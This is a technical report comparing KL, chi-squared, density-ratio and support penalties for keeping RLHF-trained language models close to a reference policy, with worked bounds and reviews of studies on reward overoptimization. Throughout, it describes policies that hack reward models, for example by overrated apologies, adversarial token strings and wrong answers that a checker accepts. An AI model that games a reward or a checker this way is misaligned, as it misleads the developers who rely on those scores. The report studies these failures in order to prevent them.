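# KL, chi-squared, density-ratio and support constraints on policies trained against learned rewards

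## Learned rewards, reference policies and data coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it because many of the qualities they want in an answer are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognize when comparing two answers. Training pushes the model towards answers with high scores, but people judge only a small sample of the answers it could give, and a high score may be wrong if the answer is unlike any they judged. Developers therefore keep the model near its starting point, usually with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Some theorists argue that this penalty is too weak. The alternatives are a chi-squared penalty, a cap on how much more likely any answer may become, and a restriction to the kinds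 of answers found in the data.

### From preference pairs to a policy

A policy, written π, is the probability distribution over a model's responses to a given prompt. Training usually begins with a model already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. That model becomes the reference policy, π_ref, against which developers measure later changes in the policy. Annotators then see two responses to each of many prompts and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives the example of a question about who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for newer information.

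A choice like this contains no number. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies one by assuming that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The reward model is typically a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single score. Developers adjust its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

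The score that comes out is the proxy reward, r̂. The true reward is the quality people actually care about, which nobody observes directly. In the second stage developers look for the policy that maximizes

(average of r̂ under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty coefficient β sets how strongly the reference policy pulls back, and a larger β keeps the new policy closer. In practice an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from each one's proxy reward, and shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The ideal solution has a closed form:

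π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra β of proxy reward makes a response about 2.7 times likelier relative to the others.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved that formula for the reward, which gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference pairs as a classification problem, without a separate reward model, although the policy's probabilities still define an implicit reward.

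### What a small average error leaves open

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) measures the quality of a reward model r̂ in the standard way, by its mean squared error against the true reward over responses drawn from π_ref. This is a sensible measure because developers can reduce the error by collecting more comparisons. But it weights each response's error by the response's probability under π_ref, so rare responses barely affect it.

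Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reference policy gives a particular response with probability one in a million. The reward model gives this response a 1 when it deserves a 0, the largest possible error, and scores every other response correctly. Its mean squared error under the reference policy is one millionth, so its root-mean-square error is 0.001, and it would score as excellent on any test that uses reference responses. If a new policy gives that response 1% of the time, the average proxy reward from the same reward model overstates the true reward by 0.01, ten times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy.

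More annotation would be slow to catch this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 comparisons and 600 sampled responses for each of 1,000 prompts. A one-in-a-million response to a given prompt has about a 0.06% chance of appearing among 600 samples, so the reward model will almost certainly have to score it by analogy with other responses. This reward extrapolation often works, or reward models would be of little use. Problems arise from optimizing a policy against the scores it gets wrong.

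Overrated and underrated responses don't cancel out, as they roughly might if the policy sampled responses without regard to their errors, because training shifts the policy toward responses with higher scores. Overrated responses become more likely, so their errors count for more, and the errors on underrated responses stop mattering as those responses lose probability.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show the effect in a very simple setting, a choice among options with fixed average payoffs and a fixed record of past tries. The best option always pays 0.5. Each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the record contains very few tries of them. There is a decent chance that one of these poor options has a single try on record, which happened to pay 1. Its recorded average is then 1, so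 the rule of picking the highest recorded average selects it. They prove that for any record of 500 tries or more, there is a problem of this type in which that rule loses nearly 0.3 in expectation, even though the best option makes up over nine-tenths of the record.

Language models behave similarly. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger N means stronger optimization. When Huang and colleagues ran it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the proxy reward stayed high. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had come to overrate responses that contained apologies, the policy produced more and more of them, and training collapsed.

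This pattern, in which proxy reward rises while true reward falls, is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of it in 2023, using a large fixed reward model in place of human judges. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, true reward first grew like the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, then stalled or declined past some point.

### Measuring the distance from the reference policy

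Every constraint in this report is a function of the density ratio w = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), which is how many times more likely a response is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. The constraints differ in how they summarize w over all responses.

- KL divergence is the average of log w under the new policy, in nats.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average of w itself under the new policy, minus 1.
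- The worst-case density ratio is the largest value of w over all responses.

If the policy raises the rare response's probability from one in a million to 1% and scales down every other response by the same small factor, the rare response's density ratio is 10,000. It contributes 0.01 × ln 10,000 ≈ 0.092 to the KL, and the other responses subtract about 0.010 because each is now 1% less likely, so the total is 0.082 nats. For chi-squared, the rare response contributes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 and the others add 0.98. After subtracting 1, the total is almost exactly 100.

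For comparison, a quite harmless policy might stop producing the rarest reference responses, which together make up 8% of the reference policy's probability, and scale up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor.

| Measure | Rare response raised to 1% | Rarest 8% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.082 nats | 0.083 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 100 | 0.087 |
| Worst-case density ratio | 10,000 | 1.09 |

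By KL the two policies are equally far from the reference. By chi-squared the first is over a thousand times farther. KL never exceeds chi-squared in this form, but chi-squared can exceed KL by any factor. (Some authors halve the chi-squared divergence, which changes nothing of substance.)

A real response of any substantial length is far rarer than one in a million, so it may help to treat the example as a class of responses, such as all those that use a particular trick. The arithmetic is the same if the relative probabilities within the class don't change. Small changes to each token (a word or part of one) can produce a ratio of 10,000. A language model builds a response token by token and the ratios multiply, so a 100-token response becomes 10,000 times as likely when each token becomes just under 10% more likely.

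The support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. If π put any probability outside the support of π_ref, then KL, chi-squared and the worst-case ratio would all be infinite. The closed-form solution above never does this, because it multiplies the reference probabilities, so any that are zero stay zero. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, describes the solution as shifting probability towards high reward while staying inside the reference's support. But a language model normally gives every string of tokens some positive probability, so its literal support excludes nothing, and methods that rely on support need a threshold. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the rare response falls outside the support.

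### Coverage and pessimism

Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the kinds of responses a policy would produce. The usual measure is the coverage coefficient C(π), the average of w under π, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. C(π) is about 101 for the policy that raises the rare response and 1.09 for the one that drops the rarest 8%. Some theorems use the stricter worst-case density ratio instead. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) treats the square root of such a coefficient as an amplification factor that multiplies the reward model's error on its own training distribution.

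Guarantees in this field bound how far the learned policy falls short of a comparator policy, often the best one available. Some need only single-policy coverage, where the data cover the comparator, while others need all-policy coverage, where the data cover every policy the algorithm could have learned. The second requirement can be much stronger. Suppose that in the problem of Rashidinejad and colleagues there are 500 recorded tries, 455 of them of the best option, and that the data distribution has the same proportions. The coefficient for the policy that always takes the best option is 500/455, or about 1.1. If the rarest option has one try, the coefficient for the policy that always takes it is 500, and an all-policy guarantee has to account for that policy too.

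Single-policy coverage can be enough if the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it scores each policy by a low estimate of its reward that allows for the uncertainty in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract from each option's recorded average a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries. With ten options, 500 tries and their formula at a confidence level of 1/500, the penalty is about 0.10 for the option with 455 tries and 2.15 for the option with one. The option with 455 tries, which is the best one, then scores 0.40. The option with one try, which happened to return a reward of 1, scores 1 − 2.15 = −1.15, so the algorithm doesn't choose it.

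Most of a language model's possible responses are never tried, so counting tries can't show how uncertain their estimated rewards are. A penalty on divergence from the reference policy has to serve as a substitute. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that chi-squared divergence works well for this purpose and KL divergence works badly.

Such arguments usually make the simplifying assumption that the reference policy and the data distribution are the same. The penalty measures how far the trained policy departs from the reference policy, π_ref. The data distribution, often written μ, generated the responses that annotators compared. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) define the two separately and note that earlier works differ on whether to equate them, but equate them for their own coverage theorems. Huang,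 Zhan and colleagues likewise assume that both responses in every pair come from π_ref.

In practice, as Tang and colleagues point out, preference data often come from earlier models or a mixture of several, and the prompts may differ as well. When the model that generated a public dataset's responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues, in the DPO paper, first train a substitute reference policy on the preferred responses to bring π_ref closer to the data. Where π_ref and the data distribution differ, a policy can stay close to π_ref and still produce responses unlike any that annotators compared.

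### KL penalties in current practice

Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty against a reference policy. In practice, the penalty is meant to prevent failures such as repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong. Practitioners also watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Early work set a target for KL and used a controller to adjust the penalty coefficient β to reach it, whereas current recipes tend to fix β at a small value, such as 0.05 in one open-source training library.

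Implementations estimate the penalty from the policy's own samples, and some clip each sample's log ratio for stability. In the running example, the rare response has a log ratio of 9.2, so a clipping threshold below that would weaken the penalty where it is most needed.

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty where a program can check the answer, as with math problems or code that must pass tests. Lambert gives examples from 2026 recipes for models that use tools. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 recipe has no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version omitted it. Lambert's explanation is that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization. The case for a constraint is therefore strongest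 where the reward is learned.

Even there the penalty does not always help. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge, since a policy kept closer to the reference is still optimizing the same faulty proxy. One experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports this for one pair of models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge not used in this training showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

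## Why a KL penalty limits reward error only weakly

We can partly calculate how well a KL penalty keeps a policy to responses that the reward model scores correctly. The reward model's error on the reference policy's responses, together with a limit on how far the new policy may move from the reference policy, determines the largest error the new policy could have. Under a KL limit, this worst-case error is surprisingly large, and it shrinks very slowly as the reward model improves.

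### Bounds on the error after the policy moves

Let e = r̂ − r be the reward model's error on a response, positive if the model overrates it. The average of e under π is the amount by which the proxy reward overstates the policy's true reward. Weighting each response by its density ratio turns an average under π_ref into an average under π, so

average of e under π = average of w · e under π_ref.

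By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average of w² under π_ref equals the average of w under π, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

average error under π ≤ √[(1 + chi-squared) × (mean squared error under π_ref)].

Tang and colleagues' amplification factor is the square root of 1 + chi-squared. They show that if the prompts shift too, this factor is at most the product of a factor for the prompts and a factor for the responses.

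In the running example, where the probability of a one-in-a-million response is raised to 1%, the bound is √101 × 0.001, or 0.01005, and the actual average error is 0.01. *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang, 2016) lists a tighter variant: the average error changes by at most its standard deviation under π_ref times the square root of chi-squared. A constant error doesn't affect this bound, which suits reward models trained on preferences, where such an error is harmless. In the example, the change in average error equals the bound.

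Under either version, reducing the reward model's error on reference responses directly lowers the worst-case error for every policy at a given chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues base much of their argument in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* on this property, and they point out that KL lacks it.

The corresponding inequality for KL is due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any positive number λ,

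average of e under π ≤ (1/λ) · [log(average of exp(λe) under π_ref) + KL].

To prove the inequality, we write the average of exp(λe) under π_ref as the average of exp(λe − log w) under π. The log of this average is at least the average of the logs, which is λ times the average error under π, minus the KL. Rearranging gives the inequality, which is tightest at the λ that minimizes the right-hand side. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) derives this bound and a chi-squared one from the same general formula for divergences.

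The KL bound depends on the average of an exponential of the error, while the chi-squared bound depends only on the mean squared error. Rare, large errors count for far more in the exponential. With a budget of 1 nat, the best λ in the running example is about 11.6. The misjudged response then adds only 0.000001 to the mean squared error but about 0.1 to the average of exp(λe), and the KL bound comes to 0.095. A better proof could not tighten this bound, because some policy within the KL budget reaches it, as Katsoulakis and colleagues note.

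For very small shifts, the KL and chi-squared bounds agree, because the KL bound approaches the error's standard deviation times √(2·KL) and chi-squared is about twice the KL. But in this example, the shift must be about a millionth of a nat to be small enough. At 1 nat, the approximation gives 0.0014, while the true worst case is 67 times larger.

The bound is simpler if the error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its exponential averages are no larger than those of a normal variable with some variance σ². The average error can then rise by at most σ√(2·KL). Mroueh proves this for the reward itself in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), and the same inequality applies to the error. However, σ² can be much larger than the actual variance. For the one-in-a-million response, the variance is 0.000001, while the smallest σ² that satisfies the definition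 is about 0.036. If further annotation made the misjudged response ten times rarer, the variance would fall by 90% but σ² by only 14%.

If the reward error is at most B in size, Pinsker's inequality bounds the change in average error by B√(2·KL). With rewards between 0 and 1, B is 1. The formula doesn't include the reward model's accuracy, so a more accurate model doesn't tighten the bound. In the running example, where the KL is 0.082, the bound is 0.40, forty times the actual error. Once the KL exceeds half a nat, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the error.

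For some errors, KL gives the better bound. Katsoulakis and colleagues studied systems with many parts. When the parts are independent, their KLs add, while their values of 1 + chi-squared multiply. Suppose the error on a 1,000-token response is the average of 1,000 independent token-level errors, each roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the policy shifts each token's distribution by a chi-squared of 0.01, or a KL of about 0.005, the average error can move by at most 0.1, which is also the KL bound. The chi-squared bound is 4.6, because 1 + chi-squared for the whole response is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000.

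KL is therefore a reasonable measure when the reward model's errors are small, numerous and unrelated. But optimization tends to find a kind of response that the reward model consistently overrates.

### How much probability each budget allows

Suppose that the reward model badly overrates some set of responses, to which the reference policy gives total probability q. The cheapest way to raise the set's probability to p is to scale up everything in it by one factor and scale down everything else by another. The three measures are then

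- KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],
- chi-squared = (p − q)² / [q(1 − q)],
- worst-case density ratio = p/q.

Solving each for p gives the largest share of its output that a policy could devote to the misjudged set.

| Reference probability of the set | KL of 1 nat | Chi-squared of 1 | Density ratio capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 11% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
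| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.003% | 0.0000002% |
| Approximate formula for small q | KL / log(1/q) | √(chi-squared × q) | M × q, for a cap of M |

The KL formula is rough (it gives 7.2% for one in a million), but it shows that the penalty is weak because the share it allows depends on the set's rarity only through a logarithm. Between the first row and the third, the set becomes 10,000 times rarer, but the share that a KL budget allows falls less than fourfold.

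A KL constraint remains weak even after we tighten its budget from 1 nat to match a chi-squared budget of 1. To match them, we can set each budget to just permit a change that developers would want to allow, such as discarding the worse half of the reference responses and doubling the probability of the rest. That policy has a chi-squared of exactly 1, a worst-case ratio of exactly 2 and a KL of 0.69 nats. A KL budget of 0.69 nats still lets the one-in-a-million set receive 6.8% of the probability.

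The table can also be read in reverse to find how rare a misjudged set must be under the reference policy to guarantee that it stays below 1% of the trained policy's output. With a ratio cap of 2, the set must be rarer than 1 in 200. With a chi-squared budget of 1, it must be rarer than about 1 in 10,000, which a large annotation effort could plausibly check. With a KL budget of 1 nat, it must be rarer than about 1 in 10⁴⁶.

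A fixed penalty coefficient does not set a KL budget. At β = 0.05, the optimal KL-penalized policy multiplies a response's relative probability by e²⁰, about 485 million, for each extra unit of proxy reward. If a response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy scores 1 and all others score 0, the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the probability.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The table shows how often a policy can produce misjudged responses, but the damage also depends on how badly the reward model misjudges them. If rarer responses can have ever larger errors, a KL limit may give no protection. This is the main result of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

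"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, as with power laws and lognormal distributions. The paper's first theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some distribution within the limit has an average reward above M.

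The proof picks a high threshold t and scales up the probabilities of all responses with rewards above t until they total c/t. These responses each have a reward of at least t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q), where q is the probability of exceeding t under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so for any choice of c, the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises while the gain in average reward stays at least about c.

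For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of a reward above t from one in a billion to 1%, which increases the average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it raises that probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000. The average reward again increases by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Chi-squared is 100,000 in the first case and 100 million in the second.

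A chi-squared limit prevents this manoeuvre whenever the reward has finite variance, since the gain is at most the standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A cap on the density ratio requires only a finite mean. A KL limit requires the mean of exp(r/β) to be finite for some β > 0, but for a heavy-tailed reward it is by definition infinite for every β. This mean is the normalizing term Z(x) in the closed-form solution to the KL-penalized problem, so that solution is undefined for every β.

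Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models. Generating text only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a token-by-token policy can reproduce any reweighting of complete responses. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their KL from the starting model goes to zero and their true reward approaches that model's.

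These theorems show only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may well not find them. An algorithm that learns from its own samples would first have to sample the necessary responses, and it would practically never draw a one-in-10¹⁸ response from the reference policy. They are more worried about training to a fixed KL target. Within that target, a light-tailed true reward can rise only a limited amount, while proxy reward can keep rising through more extreme hacks, so they expect the policy to give up quality to make room for them. They support this with a toy model but have not proved it.

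By contrast, they also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward arbitrarily large if the error X and the true reward V are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and V has no upper limit. This follows from the closed-form solution, which multiplies the reference probabilities by exp((V + X)/β), or exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Under independence, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. As long as the averages involved are finite, the policy ends up with the same true reward as if developers had optimized V itself with the same β.

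This result depends largely on the error being independent of the true reward. It is not enough for the error to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example that meets both of these weaker conditions. The true reward, V, is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If one keeps only responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold, their average true reward goes to zero as the threshold rises, because nearly all the highest proxy rewards go to middling responses with large positive errors.

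Under a stricter constraint, a cap on the density ratio, a policy maximizes its proxy reward by keeping only the top-scoring responses. Loosening the cap raises the score threshold for keeping a response. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed enough, raising that threshold eventually brings the true reward back to the base average. The cap limits the damage from heavy-tailed errors, but loosening it won't make such a proxy useful for improving the true reward.

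Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the OpenAssistant scores looked approximately normal, and Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier. On 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, a much more realistic reference policy, Starling's scores also looked approximately normal. The error can't be observed directly, but a light-tailed total score suggests that the error is light-tailed too.

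Random samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own responses. Its log-probability under Llama is about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would therefore have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would be only 0.026 higher. With the same KL divergence, a policy could sample only from the highest-scoring 1/630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses.

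A KL penalty thus works well against individual, extremely unlikely strings, for which log(1/q) is enormous, but badly against tricks that many fluent responses can share, where q might be one in a thousand or one in a million. Kwa and colleagues say the search was also limited, since it covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Their measurements don't explain why overoptimization happens, since it shouldn't if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, because responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

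In a later study, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. They deliberately made the tails of the training reward heavy by raising the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This made extreme scores far more extreme without changing the ranking of responses. Scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family whose order-2 member is log(1 + chi-squared).

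Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with arbitrary token sequences, without artificially changing the scores. This is some evidence that exploiting a reward model can itself produce heavy tails, although the model scored the sequences without the prompt, which makes it easier for nonsense to score well. They used the same penalty coefficient for every divergence. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger, which may account for part of the difference.

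### What bounded rewards change

If rewards have an upper bound, no policy can gain an unlimited amount, so catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense is impossible. Every reward model technically has such a bound, because a finite context window allows only finitely many inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. Mroueh notes that most reward models end in a linear layer, which puts no useful limit on the score.

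Developers can limit rewards by clipping them, as researchers long did with Atari game scores. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort the goal if the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Bounding the reward doesn't change the table of allowed probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a budget of 1 nat, the policy can still devote 9.5% of its output to a one-in-a-million mistake, and its proxy reward can exceed its true reward by 0.095. For bounded rewards, the number of responses that score near the maximum is what matters. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore redefines a heavy tail as one where many responses score near the maximum, and a light tail as one where such responses are exponentially rare.

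The simplest bounded reward is the 0 or 1 from an automatic checker. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 60% of the time, gives wrong answers that the checker accepts 2% of the time, and fails the rest. The ideal KL-penalized policy multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and accepted errors by the same factor, because both earn the same reward. Even as the penalty approaches zero, the policy would give about 97% correct answers and 3% accepted errors. A chi-squared penalty would also preserve this 30-to-1 ratio, since neither penalty depends on whether an accepted answer is correct.

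Real training can do worse than this ideal, because all responses share the same network weights. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that an update which favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour wrong answers that the checker accepts over correct ones. The proportion of errors can then grow while the reward rises. The paper proves that no method relying only on the checker's verdicts, including regularization, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Its remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers.

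A KL penalty can also hold back a model that is improving. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a setting in which training was already reducing the share of accepted errors. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper attributes this to KL tying the model to the reference policy's mix of correct answers and accepted errors, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

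### Experiments with KL penalties

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the classic study measuring overoptimization, included a test of the KL penalty. The study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL and a and b are fitted constants. For best-of-N sampling, it followed d(a − bd). They fitted this second curve on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

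"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" varied the KL penalty and found that a penalized run that reached a given KL had about the same gold reward as an unpenalized run stopped there. The penalized run had a higher proxy reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger. The paper concluded that the penalty acted like early stopping, and set it to zero in its other experiments.

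Early stopping is still useful if one knows when to stop, but the finding means that the penalty did not steer the policy towards better responses at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, and this seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

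Their results also suggest that KL is a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N sampling, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the gold reward or the learned one, and a small, well-targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour substantially while adding very little KL.

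Methods that skip the separate reward model, such as DPO, also overoptimize, even though they derive their training objective from a KL-penalized problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. That curve's typical prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

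More recent experiments mostly agree. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* swept the KL weight and found similar reward hacking at every setting. The paper notes that this repeats Gao and colleagues' result with newer models. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated rule systems with loopholes and found that anchoring them with KL changed their behaviour only marginally.

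In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a sweep on a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model showed that larger KL coefficients kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration, as expected. The paper's own method, which suppresses only the updates for which the reward model seems unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate KL. The paper argues that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

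The best recent evidence in favour of KL comes from experiments that move the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. In theory, i rounds of this with a coefficient β lead to the same policy as keeping the original reference and using β/i, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r̂/β). In practice, the resets worked better than either starting with a smaller coefficient or lowering it on the β/i schedule. The paper attributes this to the penalty keeping each round near a region where the reward model had proved accurate in the previous round.

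## Chi-squared penalties when learning from preference data

Developers who have a separate reward model can switch from a KL penalty to a chi-squared one by subtracting a different term from the reward. DPO's loss comes from a formula that holds only for KL, so switching penalties requires a new loss. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues derived one for a penalty that combines chi-squared with KL. Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO, and they proved a guarantee for it that needs only single-policy coverage.

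### How large a density ratio each penalty allows

The penalty in χPO is β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. At the best policy under any such penalty, raising a response's probability slightly further would cost as much in penalty as it gained in reward. For every response to a given prompt, this condition works out to

- log w = (r̂ − Z)/β under a KL penalty,
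- w + log w = (r̂ − Z)/β under the mixed penalty,

where w is the density ratio and Z is a constant for the prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Z differs between the two penalties.)

Suppose rewards run from 0 to R. Under KL, log w can differ between two responses by at most R/β, so a rare response with a high score can reach a ratio of almost exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, w + log w can differ by at most R/β. Density ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and its w + log w is at most 1. Every other response therefore has a w + log w of at most 1 + R/β, so no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β.

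| Penalty coefficient β (with R = 1) | Limit on the ratio under KL | Limit under the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 101 |

Halving β squares the limit under KL but only about doubles it under the mixed penalty. With β = 0.05, the best policy under KL gives the overrated one-in-a-million response 99.8% of the time. The best policy under the mixed penalty gives it about 0.002% of the time, or 18 times its reference probability.

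The two penalties have similar effects on modest changes. Doubling a ratio from 1 to 2 takes 0.69β of extra reward under KL and 1.69β under the mixed penalty. Doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 again takes 0.69β under KL, but about 10,000β under the mixed penalty. For ratios well below 1, log w dominates the sum, so the policy can drop poor responses almost as easily as under KL.

### Why the penalty still contains KL

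DPO requires that the rewards that would make a policy optimal can be calculated from the policy itself. This is impossible under a pure chi-squared penalty, because the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. For example, suppose half the reference responses to a prompt score 1, the other half score s, and the penalty is β = 0.05 times half the chi-squared divergence. When s is 0.9 or lower, the best policy never produces the worse half. The policy is therefore the same for s = 0.8 and s = 0, so it can't be used to calculate how often an annotator would prefer one kind of response to the other.

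Adding KL solves this. Since log w goes to minus infinity as w goes to zero, the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability, and the formula for the reward holds for every response. Huang and colleagues use a general rule from *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), by Wang, Jiang and colleagues. If the penalty is the average of f(w) under the reference policy, the reward equals β times the derivative of f at w, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The rule requires the derivative to be undefined at zero.

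For KL, f(w) is w log w, with derivative log w + 1. For half the chi-squared divergence, f(w) is ½(w − 1)², with derivative w − 1, which is defined at zero and so breaks the requirement. The sum of the two derivatives is w + log w, which χPO uses to link the density ratio to the reward. The theoretical guarantee is the same for any positive KL weight up to 1.

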